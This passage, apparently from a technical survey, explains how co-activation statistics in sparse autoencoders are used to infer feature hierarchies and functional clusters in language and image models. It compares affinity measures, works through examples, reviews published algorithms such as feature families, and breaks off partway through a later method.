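# Co-activation statistics as a basis for feature hierarchies and functional clusters in sparse autoencoders

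## What sparse autoencoders produce and why their features need organising

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can understand. These parts are called features, and an SAE produces thousands or even millions of them in no particular order. One way to organise them is to count which features fire together. If a feature for corgis fires almost only where a feature for dogs fires, the corgi feature may belong under the dog feature. If forty features often fire in the same documents, they may form a functional cluster. It is harder to tell whether such counts show how concepts are related, since two features can also fire together because their topics appear on the same web pages or because of a quirk in how the SAE learned.

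### From activations to features

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Many of the individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic of a one-layer language model, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

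The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more properties than that, some of their directions overlap, and a readout of one property also picks up a little of the others that overlap with it. This interference is tolerable as long as few properties are present at once. The explanation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the informal idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. An activation is then roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, and the task is to recover the individual directions from the sum.

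An SAE does this in two steps. An encoder turns the activation $x$, with $n$ numbers, into a much longer code $f(x)$, with $m$ numbers, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. A linear decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction $d_i$, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions, $\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. A feature is one position $i$ in the code. Its row in the encoder determines when it fires and how strongly, and its column in the decoder is the direction it adds. Training adjusts both to minimise

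$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a charge for using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The charge is what makes the problem solvable at all. With more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to rebuild the same activation, and sparsity picks out the ones that use few parts.

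SAE designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of all the values in the code. They also fixed every decoder direction at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, keeps values above it unchanged and zeroes the rest, and its loss penalises the number of nonzero values. The standard measure of an SAE's sparsity is the L0, the number of nonzero values averaged over inputs. TopK fixes the number of nonzero values in advance for every token, while JumpReLU lets it vary between tokens.

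Researchers usually inspect a feature by looking at text snippets, with the tokens on which it fires highlighted, and a list of the output tokens it makes more likely. One feature in Bricken and colleagues' smallest SAE fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words like "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The researcher then labels the feature with a guess at the concept, or property of the input, that it responds to. The feature may miss half the cases its label covers, and a clear label does not establish that the network uses the feature for anything. Shi and colleagues point to SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. SAEs may not even be needed for a sparse description. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the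 Neuron Basis* that the neurons of a model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

SAEs also produce a very large number of features. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features at three places in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Even at the smaller width, this comes to over a million features. A single SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs that might be related, and the features' numbers don't indicate which ones are. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that mark a word's first letter in a 16,000-feature SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. For the letter L they found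 two, number 7112 for lower case and number 7657 for upper case. They could find the pair because they had already trained a probe (a simple classifier) for "starts with L" and searched for features that aligned with it. Someone who didn't already have the concept in mind would have had to find both by chance.

### Feature splitting

The first sign that features might have some order among them came from training SAEs of different sizes on the same activations. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues got one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they got three, which together covered roughly the same tokens as the original feature. One fired more on letters and another on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which the researchers worked out after noticing that it fired strongly on a token that decodes to six spaces.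 With 16,384 features there were many more base64 features. This replacement of one broad feature by several narrower ones in a larger SAE is called feature splitting.

Feature splitting looks a lot like a taxonomy, with a small SAE's features as genera and a large SAE's features as species. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of very specific features, which fall into groups of similar ones, and that a small SAE summarises each group. But when they traced features for technical writing across three SAE sizes, the result was not a strict tree, because features at one size both split and merged to form those at the next.

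When an SAE splits a general concept into narrower features, it often keeps no feature for the general concept. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), an SAE may learn one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation marks in general. Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the network may still have the general concept, because the training objective splits hierarchies whether or not the network has them. Dorrell also shows that, in the limit of a very wide SAE, the best solution gives every separate direction in the data its own feature, so a distinction between two narrow features may not matter to the network.

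*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, with a method that decomposes the network's weights. As the number of available features rose from 4,000 to 32,000, the number that transcoders used rose almost in proportion. The weight-based method stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 components however many it had available. The number of features therefore depends on the tool, so feature splitting is a reason to look for a hierarchy but rather weak evidence about which hierarchy is there.

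### Why a language model might represent hierarchies

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives a more principled reason. Its theory concerns the last step of a language model, where every token $y$ in the vocabulary has a vector $g(y)$. The better $g(y)$ lines up with the vector of the text so far, the higher the probability the model gives $y$. The theory assigns each concept the set of tokens that fall under it, so the set for "mammal" includes "dog" and "Tiger". A concept is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's.

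They then ask what a vector for "animal" would have to do to deserve the name. Adding it to the text's vector should make it more likely that the next word is an animal, and it should leave the odds between one animal and another alone. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal". It follows that every animal word must have the same inner product with the animal vector, some constant $b$: a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. Now subtract the vector of a mammal word from that of a bird word. The inner product of the difference with the animal vector is $b - b = 0$, so the direction that leads from mammals to birds is perpendicular to the animal direction. Their theorem extends this to parent and child,

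$$\ell_{parent} \perp (\ell_{child} - \ell_{parent})$$

where $\ell$ is the vector of a concept. A specific concept is then its general concept plus a perpendicular refinement. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, put it as "corgi" being "dog" plus "corgi, given dog".

Park and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each noun concept's vector from 70% of its words, and the held-out words projected onto it about as the theory predicts. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average and those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06, though individual pairs varied by about 1.2 either way. The cosine between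 a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, but not when a random concept replaced the parent.

How much of this reflects meaning is disputed. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same perpendicular pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. One reason is that mammal words are a subset of animal words, and two vectors estimated from nested sets obey the theorem even when the word vectors are shuffled at random. Park replied that the team had controlled for this by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, which breaks the nesting. The shuffled vectors then lost the pattern, while the real ones kept it. That seems a fair answer to the objection about nested sets.

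Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet also appear near each other in text more often. From this alone they derive a geometry that separates plants from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They find this geometry in both Gemma 2B and word2vec, a much simpler word-embedding method. A model can therefore acquire it from word statistics, without any special mechanism for representing "is a kind of". This supports using co-firing to find feature hierarchies, because co-occurrence carries taxonomic information, but a taxonomy in the model may reflect nothing more than co-occurrence.

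The theory also has a limited scope. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it covers only concepts that a single token can express, which excludes cases such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player. Park and colleagues also confine it to the final layer, but researchers train many SAEs on earlier layers. The prediction also fails for mathematical concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied Park and colleagues' method of estimating vectors to 120 pairs of a mathematical concept and its ancestor in two reasoning models. The cosine that should have been zero was about −0.67, compared with −0.70 for unrelated concepts. Any two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give about −0.71, so the parent and child vectors had almost nothing in common.

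### Hierarchies and clusters

One might look for two kinds of structure in a list of features. A hierarchy is a directed relation from general to specific. Chanin and colleagues define one feature as the parent of another if the first fires every time the second does. For example, "corgi" implies "dog", but not the reverse. A functional cluster is an undirected group of features that the network uses together. The practical sign of a cluster is that its features tend to activate together, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a "feature family" this way.

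A cluster need not contain a parent feature. Bricken and colleagues describe chains in which one feature makes certain tokens more likely, and those tokens then activate another feature at the next step. These features belong together, but none is a kind of another. Hierarchies and clusters can also overlap. The features for base64 letters and base64 digits have a natural common parent, base64 as a whole. Because they prefer different tokens of the same strings, they look unrelated when co-activation is counted by token but closely related when it is counted by document.

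A trained SAE provides neither a feature hierarchy nor functional clusters. Swapping any two features, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, leaves the reconstruction and the loss unchanged, so the order of the features is arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The sparsity penalty treats the features as independent. They are combined only in the reconstruction, which adds up their contributions without recording that one concept falls under another. Park and colleagues expect hierarchical concepts to be difficult for SAEs because the directions for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" share a large component and are hard to separate. They suggest that a dictionary of "animal" plus the differences from it would separate more cleanly.

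Standard training may even work against parent-child relations between features. Under Chanin and colleagues' definition, a child feature fires only when its parent is active. Dorrell proves that, in an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, no optimal feature fires only when some other feature is active. In real SAEs, the parent often fails to fire where the child does, an effect known as absorption. Researchers therefore either infer the relations from the firing records of a trained SAE or change the training so that the SAE has a hierarchy from the start.

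## Turning firing records into measures of relatedness

To infer relations between the features of a trained SAE, researchers run a large sample of text or images through the model and record which features fire on which inputs. The record is a matrix $A$ with a row for each input and a column for each feature, where $A_{ki}$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires on input $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. In the product $A^\top A$, the entry $n_{ij}$ is the number of inputs on which features $i$ and $j$ both fire, and the diagonal entry $n_i$ is the number on which feature $i$ fires.

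Features that fire often have high co-activation counts with almost every other feature, so researchers usually convert the counts into an affinity, a score that corrects for how often each feature fires. They first have to define what firing means and what a single input is, and both choices can change the result a good deal.

### What counts as firing

The simplest rule counts a feature as firing whenever its activation is above zero. *Tree SAE* warns that measures of co-activation are very sensitive to this choice, because a faint activation then counts as much as a strong one. Many researchers therefore use a higher threshold. In a 2024 LessWrong post, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom ignored activations below 1.5 in SAEs for GPT-2 Small to reduce noise. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used a threshold of 1 for an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2b.

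A single cut-off can remove far more firings from some features than from others. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINO, reports that features differ markedly in how strongly they fire when active. A cut-off of 1 could therefore remove most of one feature's firings and none of another's. This can greatly change how well a candidate parent appears to cover its child. Suppose a feature for animals fires on every token where a feature for dogs fires, but only faintly on 40% of them. With a cut-off at zero, the animal feature covers all of the dog feature's tokens. With a slightly higher cut-off that removes the faint firings, it covers only 60%.

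Some SAE designs require a further decision about what counts as firing. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a feature fires on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) removes this dependence by giving each feature its own fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens so that the feature fires about as often as it did under BatchTopK. Values can also be negative in the design used in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which counts any nonzero value as firing and repeats its analysis for positive and negative values separately.

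### From counts to affinities

With $N$ inputs in total, every pair of features has four counts:

| | $j$ fires | $j$ does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **$i$ fires** | $n_{ij}$ | $n_i - n_{ij}$ |
| **$i$ does not fire** | $n_j - n_{ij}$ | $N - n_i - n_j + n_{ij}$ |

The most direct measure is the conditional probability $P(i \mid j) = n_{ij}/n_j$, the share of $j$'s firings on which $i$ also fires. If $i$ is a candidate parent and $j$ a candidate child, this is called activation coverage. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, use it to score how far a child's presence implies its parent's. The measure is directed, like the parent-child relation. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compute the same kind of measure by dividing each co-activation count by the frequency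 of one of the two features.

A conditional probability is hard to interpret without a baseline. If two features fired independently, the probability of both firing on an input would be the product of their separate rates, and the expected number of joint firings would be $n_i n_j / N$. Lift is the observed number of joint firings divided by this expected number. It also equals $P(i \mid j)/P(i)$, the coverage divided by the parent's overall firing rate, and is the same whichever feature is treated as the parent. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of lift called normalised pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the lift divided by $-\log(n_{ij}/N)$. It is 0 when the features fire independently and 1 when they only ever fire together.

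Li and colleagues compare five other measures, all symmetric. Jaccard similarity is the number of inputs on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. The Dice coefficient divides twice the joint count by the sum of the two separate counts. It always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides the joint count by the count of the rarer feature, which makes it the larger of the two conditional probabilities. The simple matching coefficient is the share of inputs on which the features agree, including those on which neither fires. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones:

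$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i (N-n_i)\, n_j (N-n_j)}}$$

Its numerator is zero when the joint count is exactly what independence predicts.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses another symmetric measure, normalised mutual information. It compares each cell's share of the inputs with the share expected under independence and sums over all four cells of the table. It then divides the sum by $\sqrt{H_i H_j}$, where $H$ is the entropy of a feature's firing. Mutual information has no sign, so two features that fire together less often than chance can in principle score as high as two that fire together more often.

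### Two candidate parents for "dog"

Suppose that in 100,000 tokens an "animal" feature fires on 1,000 and a "dog" feature fires on 100, always on tokens where "animal" also fires. A third, dense feature fires on 20,000 tokens, including 95 of the 100 where "dog" fires. In the table, $j$ is "dog" and $i$ is the candidate parent.

| Measure | Formula | Direction | "Animal" and "dog" | Dense feature and "dog" |
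|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, $P(i \mid j)$ | $n_{ij}/n_j$ | directed | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Reverse, $P(j \mid i)$ | $n_{ij}/n_i$ | directed | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Lift | $N n_{ij}/(n_i n_j)$ | symmetric | 100 | 4.75 |
| Jaccard | $n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j-n_{ij})$ | symmetric | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Dice | $2n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j)$ | symmetric | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| Overlap | $n_{ij}/\min(n_i,n_j)$ | symmetric | 1.0 | 0.95 |
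| Simple matching | $(N-n_i-n_j+2n_{ij})/N$ | symmetric | 0.991 | 0.801 |
| Phi | see above | symmetric | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Coverage alone doesn't distinguish the two candidate parents. A cut-off of 0.9 would accept both, and if "animal" had failed to fire on just ten of the dog tokens, the dense feature would have had higher coverage. The overlap coefficient has the same weakness. The candidates do differ in how many joint firings with "dog" we would expect if the features fired independently, which is one for "animal" and 20 for the dense feature.

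Simple matching separates the two here, but for a poor reason. Most features are inactive on most tokens, so nearly all the agreement comes from tokens where neither feature fires. Two features that each fire 100 times but never together score 0.998, higher than "animal" and "dog".

Jaccard and phi work well in this example, but they give low scores to a rare child of a common parent, even if the child never fires without the parent. Suppose a feature for axolotls fires five times, always with "animal". Its coverage is 1.0, but its Jaccard similarity with "animal" is 0.005 and its phi is 0.07, about the same as for the dense feature and "dog". When a child fires only when its parent does, Jaccard equals the child's count divided by the parent's, and phi is roughly the square root of that ratio. Levinson argues that changes in firing rates do not by themselves change phi, because the formula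 corrects for them. This is true for unrelated features, whose phi is zero whatever their firing rates, but not for nested ones.

Lift gives 100 for the axolotl pair, just as for "dog", but it can never exceed one divided by the parent's firing rate. A feature that fires on a fifth of all tokens therefore has a lift of at most 5 with any other feature, even if it is a valid feature for nouns. If the dense feature in the example were a noun feature, "dog" might well belong under it, but every number in the table would be the same. No formula based on these four counts can distinguish a very general concept from a feature that fires often for some unrelated reason. *Tree SAE* describes a real case of the latter.

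Researchers often remove dense features as a precaution before looking for relations, but they differ on what "dense" means. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses the word for features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), Deng, Hu and colleagues remove features that fire on more than 1%. The "animal" feature in the example fires on exactly 1% of tokens, so it would fall just within that limit.

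### Using the strength of activations

All the measures so far ignore how strongly a feature fires. The Pearson correlation uses the activation values themselves:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (f_i(x_k)-\bar f_i)(f_j(x_k)-\bar f_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (f_i(x_k)-\bar f_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (f_j(x_k)-\bar f_j)^2}}$$

Here $f_i(x_k)$ is the value of feature $i$ on input $k$, and $\bar f_i$ is its average over all inputs. When the values are only zeros and ones, this is phi. A simpler alternative multiplies the two features' values on each input and adds up the products. O'Neill and colleagues compute a matrix of these sums alongside their plain counts, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a study of SAEs mostly for image models, uses one to see how varied the combinations of active features are. The entries depend on both frequency and strength, although *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes them as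 showing how frequently two concepts co-activate. One joint firing at strengths of 10 and 10 adds as much as a hundred joint firings at 1 and 1.

Pearson correlation corrects for the scale of each feature, but it can be misleading on short texts. Deng and colleagues compute it over the tokens of a single prompt and link two features if it exceeds 0.9. Their capital-city prompts are about thirty words long. If two features each fire on only one token, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1, so a near-perfect score may reflect a single coincidence.

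Firing strength can also be used to test whether a parent fires harder when its child does. For this, Grandien and colleagues use Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, because they expect the two strengths to rise together but not necessarily linearly. They compute it between a parent and its strongest child, only on inputs where at least one child is active. A pair can have a coverage of 1.0 and still have a negative correlation if the parent always fires but fires more weakly as the child gets stronger.

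### What counts as one input

Clarke and colleagues count co-activation token by token. Two features that often fire on the same token are likely to describe it in related ways, as "dog" and "animal" do. Li and colleagues use blocks of 256 tokens, taking at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents, and count two features as co-occurring if both fire anywhere in the block. Jiang and colleagues use whole documents, keeping each feature's highest value on any token. O'Neill and colleagues must use whole abstracts of scientific papers, because their SAE works on a single vector for each abstract.

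Counting co-activation over larger units shifts the measure from shared meaning towards shared topic. Features for "goalkeeper" and "referee" may never fire on the same word, but they'll fire in the same match reports. The same choice of unit arises with images. *From Flat to Hierarchical* trains on about 261 vectors per picture for one of its models, nearly all of them for small patches. Grandien and colleagues mostly use one vector for the whole picture, so a feature for rackets and a feature for tennis can co-activate even when no patch shows both.

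Two experiments by Jiang and colleagues show that document-level co-activation need not reflect a relation between concepts. They used an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for pairs of features with high normalised mutual information but dissimilar labels. In a sample of the Pile, a large public collection of text, features for questions and answers co-occurred with features for software, and biographical features with features for categories. The researchers read the texts and found that the first pair came from discussions in the style of the programming site Stack Exchange, and the second from Wikipedia articles that list their categories. In the other experiment, they created a correlation by adding ten Croatian texts full of emojis to 990 ordinary ones, and the method found that features for Slavic languages and emojis co-occurred. This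 result served their aim of finding quirks in datasets, but it would not justify putting emojis under Croatian in a taxonomy.

Document counts also include the relations that token counts capture. Jiang and colleagues found pairs of features that co-occurred in documents mainly because they fired on the same token or on neighbouring ones. Some of these pairs were one concept with two poor labels, and in others a rare token activated both features. The researchers filtered out such pairs as trivial, but the same-token pairs would be the more interesting ones for someone looking for parent and child features.

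Counting over larger units also raises firing rates. A feature that fires on a random 1% of tokens would fire at least once in 92% of 256-token blocks. Real firings come in bunches, so the actual figure is lower, but a feature that is sparse on tokens can easily be dense on blocks. A density cut-off chosen for one unit therefore doesn't carry over to another.

Variation in document length can make unrelated features look related, because features have more chances to fire in long documents. Suppose half of the documents are short and half long, and two unrelated features each appear in 10% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones. Each then appears in 30% of all documents, so independence predicts that 9% contain both. The true figure is 13%, a lift of 1.4. Using blocks of fixed length largely avoids this problem. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead controls for length when measuring whether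 a feature persists through a text. It measures how often the feature fires in both of two adjacent chunks of a document, then subtracts the rate for chunks of matching length from different documents. Researchers could apply the same subtraction to pairs of different features.

### Chance and special tokens

Small counts make all of these measures unreliable. If a child fires three times and the parent fires each time, the measured coverage is 1.0, but a true coverage of only 0.37 would produce the same result one time in twenty. For 100 out of 100, that true coverage rises to 0.97. Both figures assume that firings are independent, but ten firings in one document are closer to a single observation.

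The number of pairs makes this problem worse. If an SAE had 16,384 features and each fired at random on ten out of 100,000 tokens, the expected number of joint firings for any one pair would be 0.001. But across 134 million pairs, about 134,000 would fire together at least once, with a lift of 1,000 or more. About fifty would do so twice, giving them a Jaccard similarity of 0.11, slightly higher than that of "animal" and "dog".

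More data helps, but larger SAEs need much more of it. Levinson measured phi for the roughly 209 million pairs of features in a 20,480-feature SAE, using 35 million tokens. At that SAE's average firing rate, chance alone would produce about 340 joint firings per pair. For a 65,536-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9B, Levinson used only 5 million tokens, and chance would produce about 12 joint firings per pair at that SAE's average rate. Levinson calls this second scan underpowered and treats its results as only directional.

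In the larger scan, about 76% of the pairs had a negative phi, the median was around −0.0005, and the most strongly co-activating pairs reached about 0.13, well below the 0.31 for "animal" and "dog". The negative values carry little information. Two features that each fire on 0.3% of tokens and never together have a phi of only −0.003, so phi barely distinguishes features that exclude each other from unrelated ones.

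A high affinity should therefore be compared with what chance would give for features of the same frequency. Clarke and colleagues compare the observed co-activation rate of two features with the product of their separate rates. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* matches features across two SAEs by Jaccard similarity and treats a best match below 0.1 as a sign that a feature is new. For each feature, it also draws 20 random sets of inputs, each the same size as the feature's real set of firings. These random sets also routinely scored below 0.1, so rarity explained part of the apparent novelty. *Into the Rabbit Hull* compares its co-activation matrix with one made from random activations of equal sparsity, and with a shuffled copy of the matrix itself. It also found three features that fire across the entire dataset, which gives each of them a coverage of 1.0 and a lift of exactly 1 with every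 other feature.

None of these comparisons removes the effect of special tokens. Many language models put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of every text, and unrelated features may fire on it. Suppose the 100,000 tokens come from 1,000 texts, and two features both fire on all 1,000 opening tokens. Each also fires on 100 other tokens, none of them shared. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.83, but without the opening tokens it is zero. Clarke and colleagues found that the opening token caused so much co-activation in Gemma-2-2b that their automatic procedure chose a very high cut-off. They then excluded all tokens that mark beginnings, ends and padding. Deng and colleagues also exclude the opening token.

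Grandien and colleagues split their data to guard against pairs that qualify by chance. They choose parents and children on one set of 500,000 images and compute the scores on another 500,000, where a chance pair is unlikely to score well again. Splitting doesn't help when features fire together because of an opening token or a website's page layout, since these appear in both halves of the data.

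## Building parent and child graphs from a trained autoencoder

To turn affinities into a hierarchy, researchers must decide which features to link and which feature in each pair is the parent. Published methods do this with a few simple rules, which differ between methods. Some rules can put a feature in a family whose top feature almost never fires with it.

### Feature families

O'Neill and colleagues call their hierarchies feature families. Each has a frequent parent feature and several rarer children. They first set aside features with unclear meanings. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labels each feature after reading the five abstracts on which it fires most strongly and some on which it doesn't fire. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then sees only the label and predicts whether the feature fires on six randomly chosen abstracts, three of which actually activate it. A feature stays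 in if the predictions have an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of at least 0.8 and a correlation of at least 0.8 with the true firings. The algorithm then has six steps:

1. Divide each co-activation count by the frequency of one of the two features, $C_{ij} = n_{ij}/(n_i + \epsilon)$, where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Set values below 0.1 to zero.
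2. Build a maximum spanning tree. One way is to link the strongest pair first, continue in order of strength, and skip any link that would close a loop.
3. Point every link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one.
4. Start at each root, a feature that no link points to, and follow the links to the end of every branch (a depth-first search). The root and everything below it form a family, and branches form smaller families inside it.
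5. Remove the parents, build a new tree from the remaining features and collect its families. O'Neill and colleagues run three rounds in total, because later rounds add few new families.
6. Discard duplicates. Two families count as duplicates if they share more than 60% of their combined members.

### Five features by hand

Suppose an SAE has five astronomy features and we run it on 10,000 abstracts. The "galaxies" feature fires on 1,000 of them, "star formation" on 400, "starbursts" (galaxies that form stars exceptionally fast) on 100, "dwarf galaxies" on 80 and "protostars" on 50.

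Step 1 gives two values for each pair, depending on which feature's frequency we divide by, but a spanning tree needs one. O'Neill and colleagues don't specify which to use. The table uses the larger value, which is the share of the rarer feature's firings in which the other feature also fires.

| Pair | Joint firings | Share of the rarer feature's firings | First round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, dwarf galaxies | 76 | 0.95 | link |
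| Star formation, protostars | 46 | 0.92 | link |
| Galaxies, starbursts | 90 | 0.90 | link |
| Galaxies, star formation | 340 | 0.85 | link |
| Star formation, starbursts | 80 | 0.80 | skip, closes a loop |
| Star formation, dwarf galaxies | 6 | 0.075 | below 0.1 |
| Starbursts, dwarf galaxies | 4 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| Galaxies, protostars | 2 | 0.04 | below 0.1 |

The features in each of the other two pairs never fire together. All five features are now in one family, with "galaxies" as the root. Its children are "dwarf galaxies", "starbursts" and "star formation", and "protostars" is a child of "star formation".

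In this family, "starbursts" isn't a child of "star formation", although they share 80 abstracts, because "galaxies" already connects them. "Protostars" belongs to the "galaxies" family even though "galaxies" fires on only two of the 50 abstracts where "protostars" fires. The algorithm checks each link separately, so a feature at the bottom of a chain may overlap very little with the one at the top.

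In the second round we remove "galaxies". "Star formation" is now the root, and "starbursts" and "protostars" are its children. This family shares three of five members with the first, an overlap of 0.6. We keep it because only families with an overlap above 0.6 are deleted as duplicates. In the third round we remove "star formation", and the remaining three features have no links.

The extra rounds recover the missing link, but only in a separate family. A tree of five features has four links, so if it has a single root, every other feature has exactly one parent. The tree therefore cannot show that a starburst is both a kind of galaxy and a case of star formation.

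If we had used the smaller of the two values instead, "dwarf galaxies" would have dropped out because it accounts for only 7.6% of the firings of "galaxies". "Starbursts" would have gone under "star formation".

The rule for the direction of links assumes that a more frequent feature is more general, which fails when a narrow topic is popular. In machine-learning abstracts, a feature for deep learning could well fire more often than one for artificial intelligence. If the two were linked, the algorithm would make artificial intelligence a child of deep learning. The threshold of 0.1 is also rather low. The "Galaxies" feature fires on a tenth of all abstracts, so chance alone would give it an average value of 0.1 with unrelated features.

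### How the families scored

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs of various sizes on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and, separately, of about 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. They scored the families of three SAEs from each field. A typical family had five to seven features. For each family, GPT-4o wrote one description based on the members' labels, then used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family.

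| Abstracts | Features (active per abstract) | F1 | Correlation | Parent-child to child-child ratio | Share of features in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 (16) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 0.36 |
| Astronomy | 6,144 (32) | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 0.31 |
| Astronomy | 9,216 (64) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 0.24 |
| Machine learning | 3,072 (16) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 0.23 |
| Machine learning | 6,144 (32) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 0.30 |
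| Machine learning | 9,216 (64) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0.41 |

A clean family has an F1 score and a correlation of at least 0.8 each. Even in the best case, most features don't belong to a clean family. O'Neill and colleagues show some of the low-scoring families and consider them mostly spurious.

In a real hierarchy, children should often fire with their parent but rarely with each other. Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) call this pattern a "sparse block diagonal" in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, a workshop version of the study. If we sort the co-activation matrix by family, the high counts form blocks along the diagonal, and within each block the counts for pairs of siblings are low or zero.

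The ratio in the table compares how often parents fire with their children to how often siblings fire with each other. For the machine-learning SAE with 9,216 features it is only 1.22, so its families look more like undirected clusters. The astronomy ratios are much higher, but they are weaker evidence of hierarchy than they seem, because the algorithm always picks the more frequent feature as the parent, and frequent features fire more often alongside all other features. If all features fired independently and the parent was ten times as frequent as each child, the ratio would be 10. The ratio also correlated only weakly (0.22) with how interpretable a family was.

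O'Neill and colleagues also used the features to steer a literature search. For 50 queries in each field, they switched off one active feature in the query's embedding and strengthened an unrelated one. A language model then compared the search results from before and after the edit and guessed, from five options, which features had changed. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the old and new queries, it guessed right about 20% more often than when another language model had rewritten the query's text instead.

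When they turned whole families up or down, accuracy was similar to that for single features, but this method beat rewriting only when they turned families down. They suggest this is because more of a general topic doesn't have to mean more of all its subtopics. The families therefore seem useful for removing a topic from a search. But the experiment adjusted every member, including the parent, in the same way, so it doesn't test whether the algorithm picked the right parent.

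### Weighted conditional probabilities

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, build a graph without a spanning tree, so a feature can have any number of parents. They work with images. Their SAE has 8,192 features, about 12 of which are active on each image patch, and takes its input from CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. They count co-activation by patch so that a field and a cow in the same photograph don't end up as parent and child. For a candidate parent $i$ and child $j$ they compute

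$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k:\; i \text{ and } j \text{ fire}} f_j(x_k)}{\sum_{k:\; j \text{ fires}} f_j(x_k)}$$

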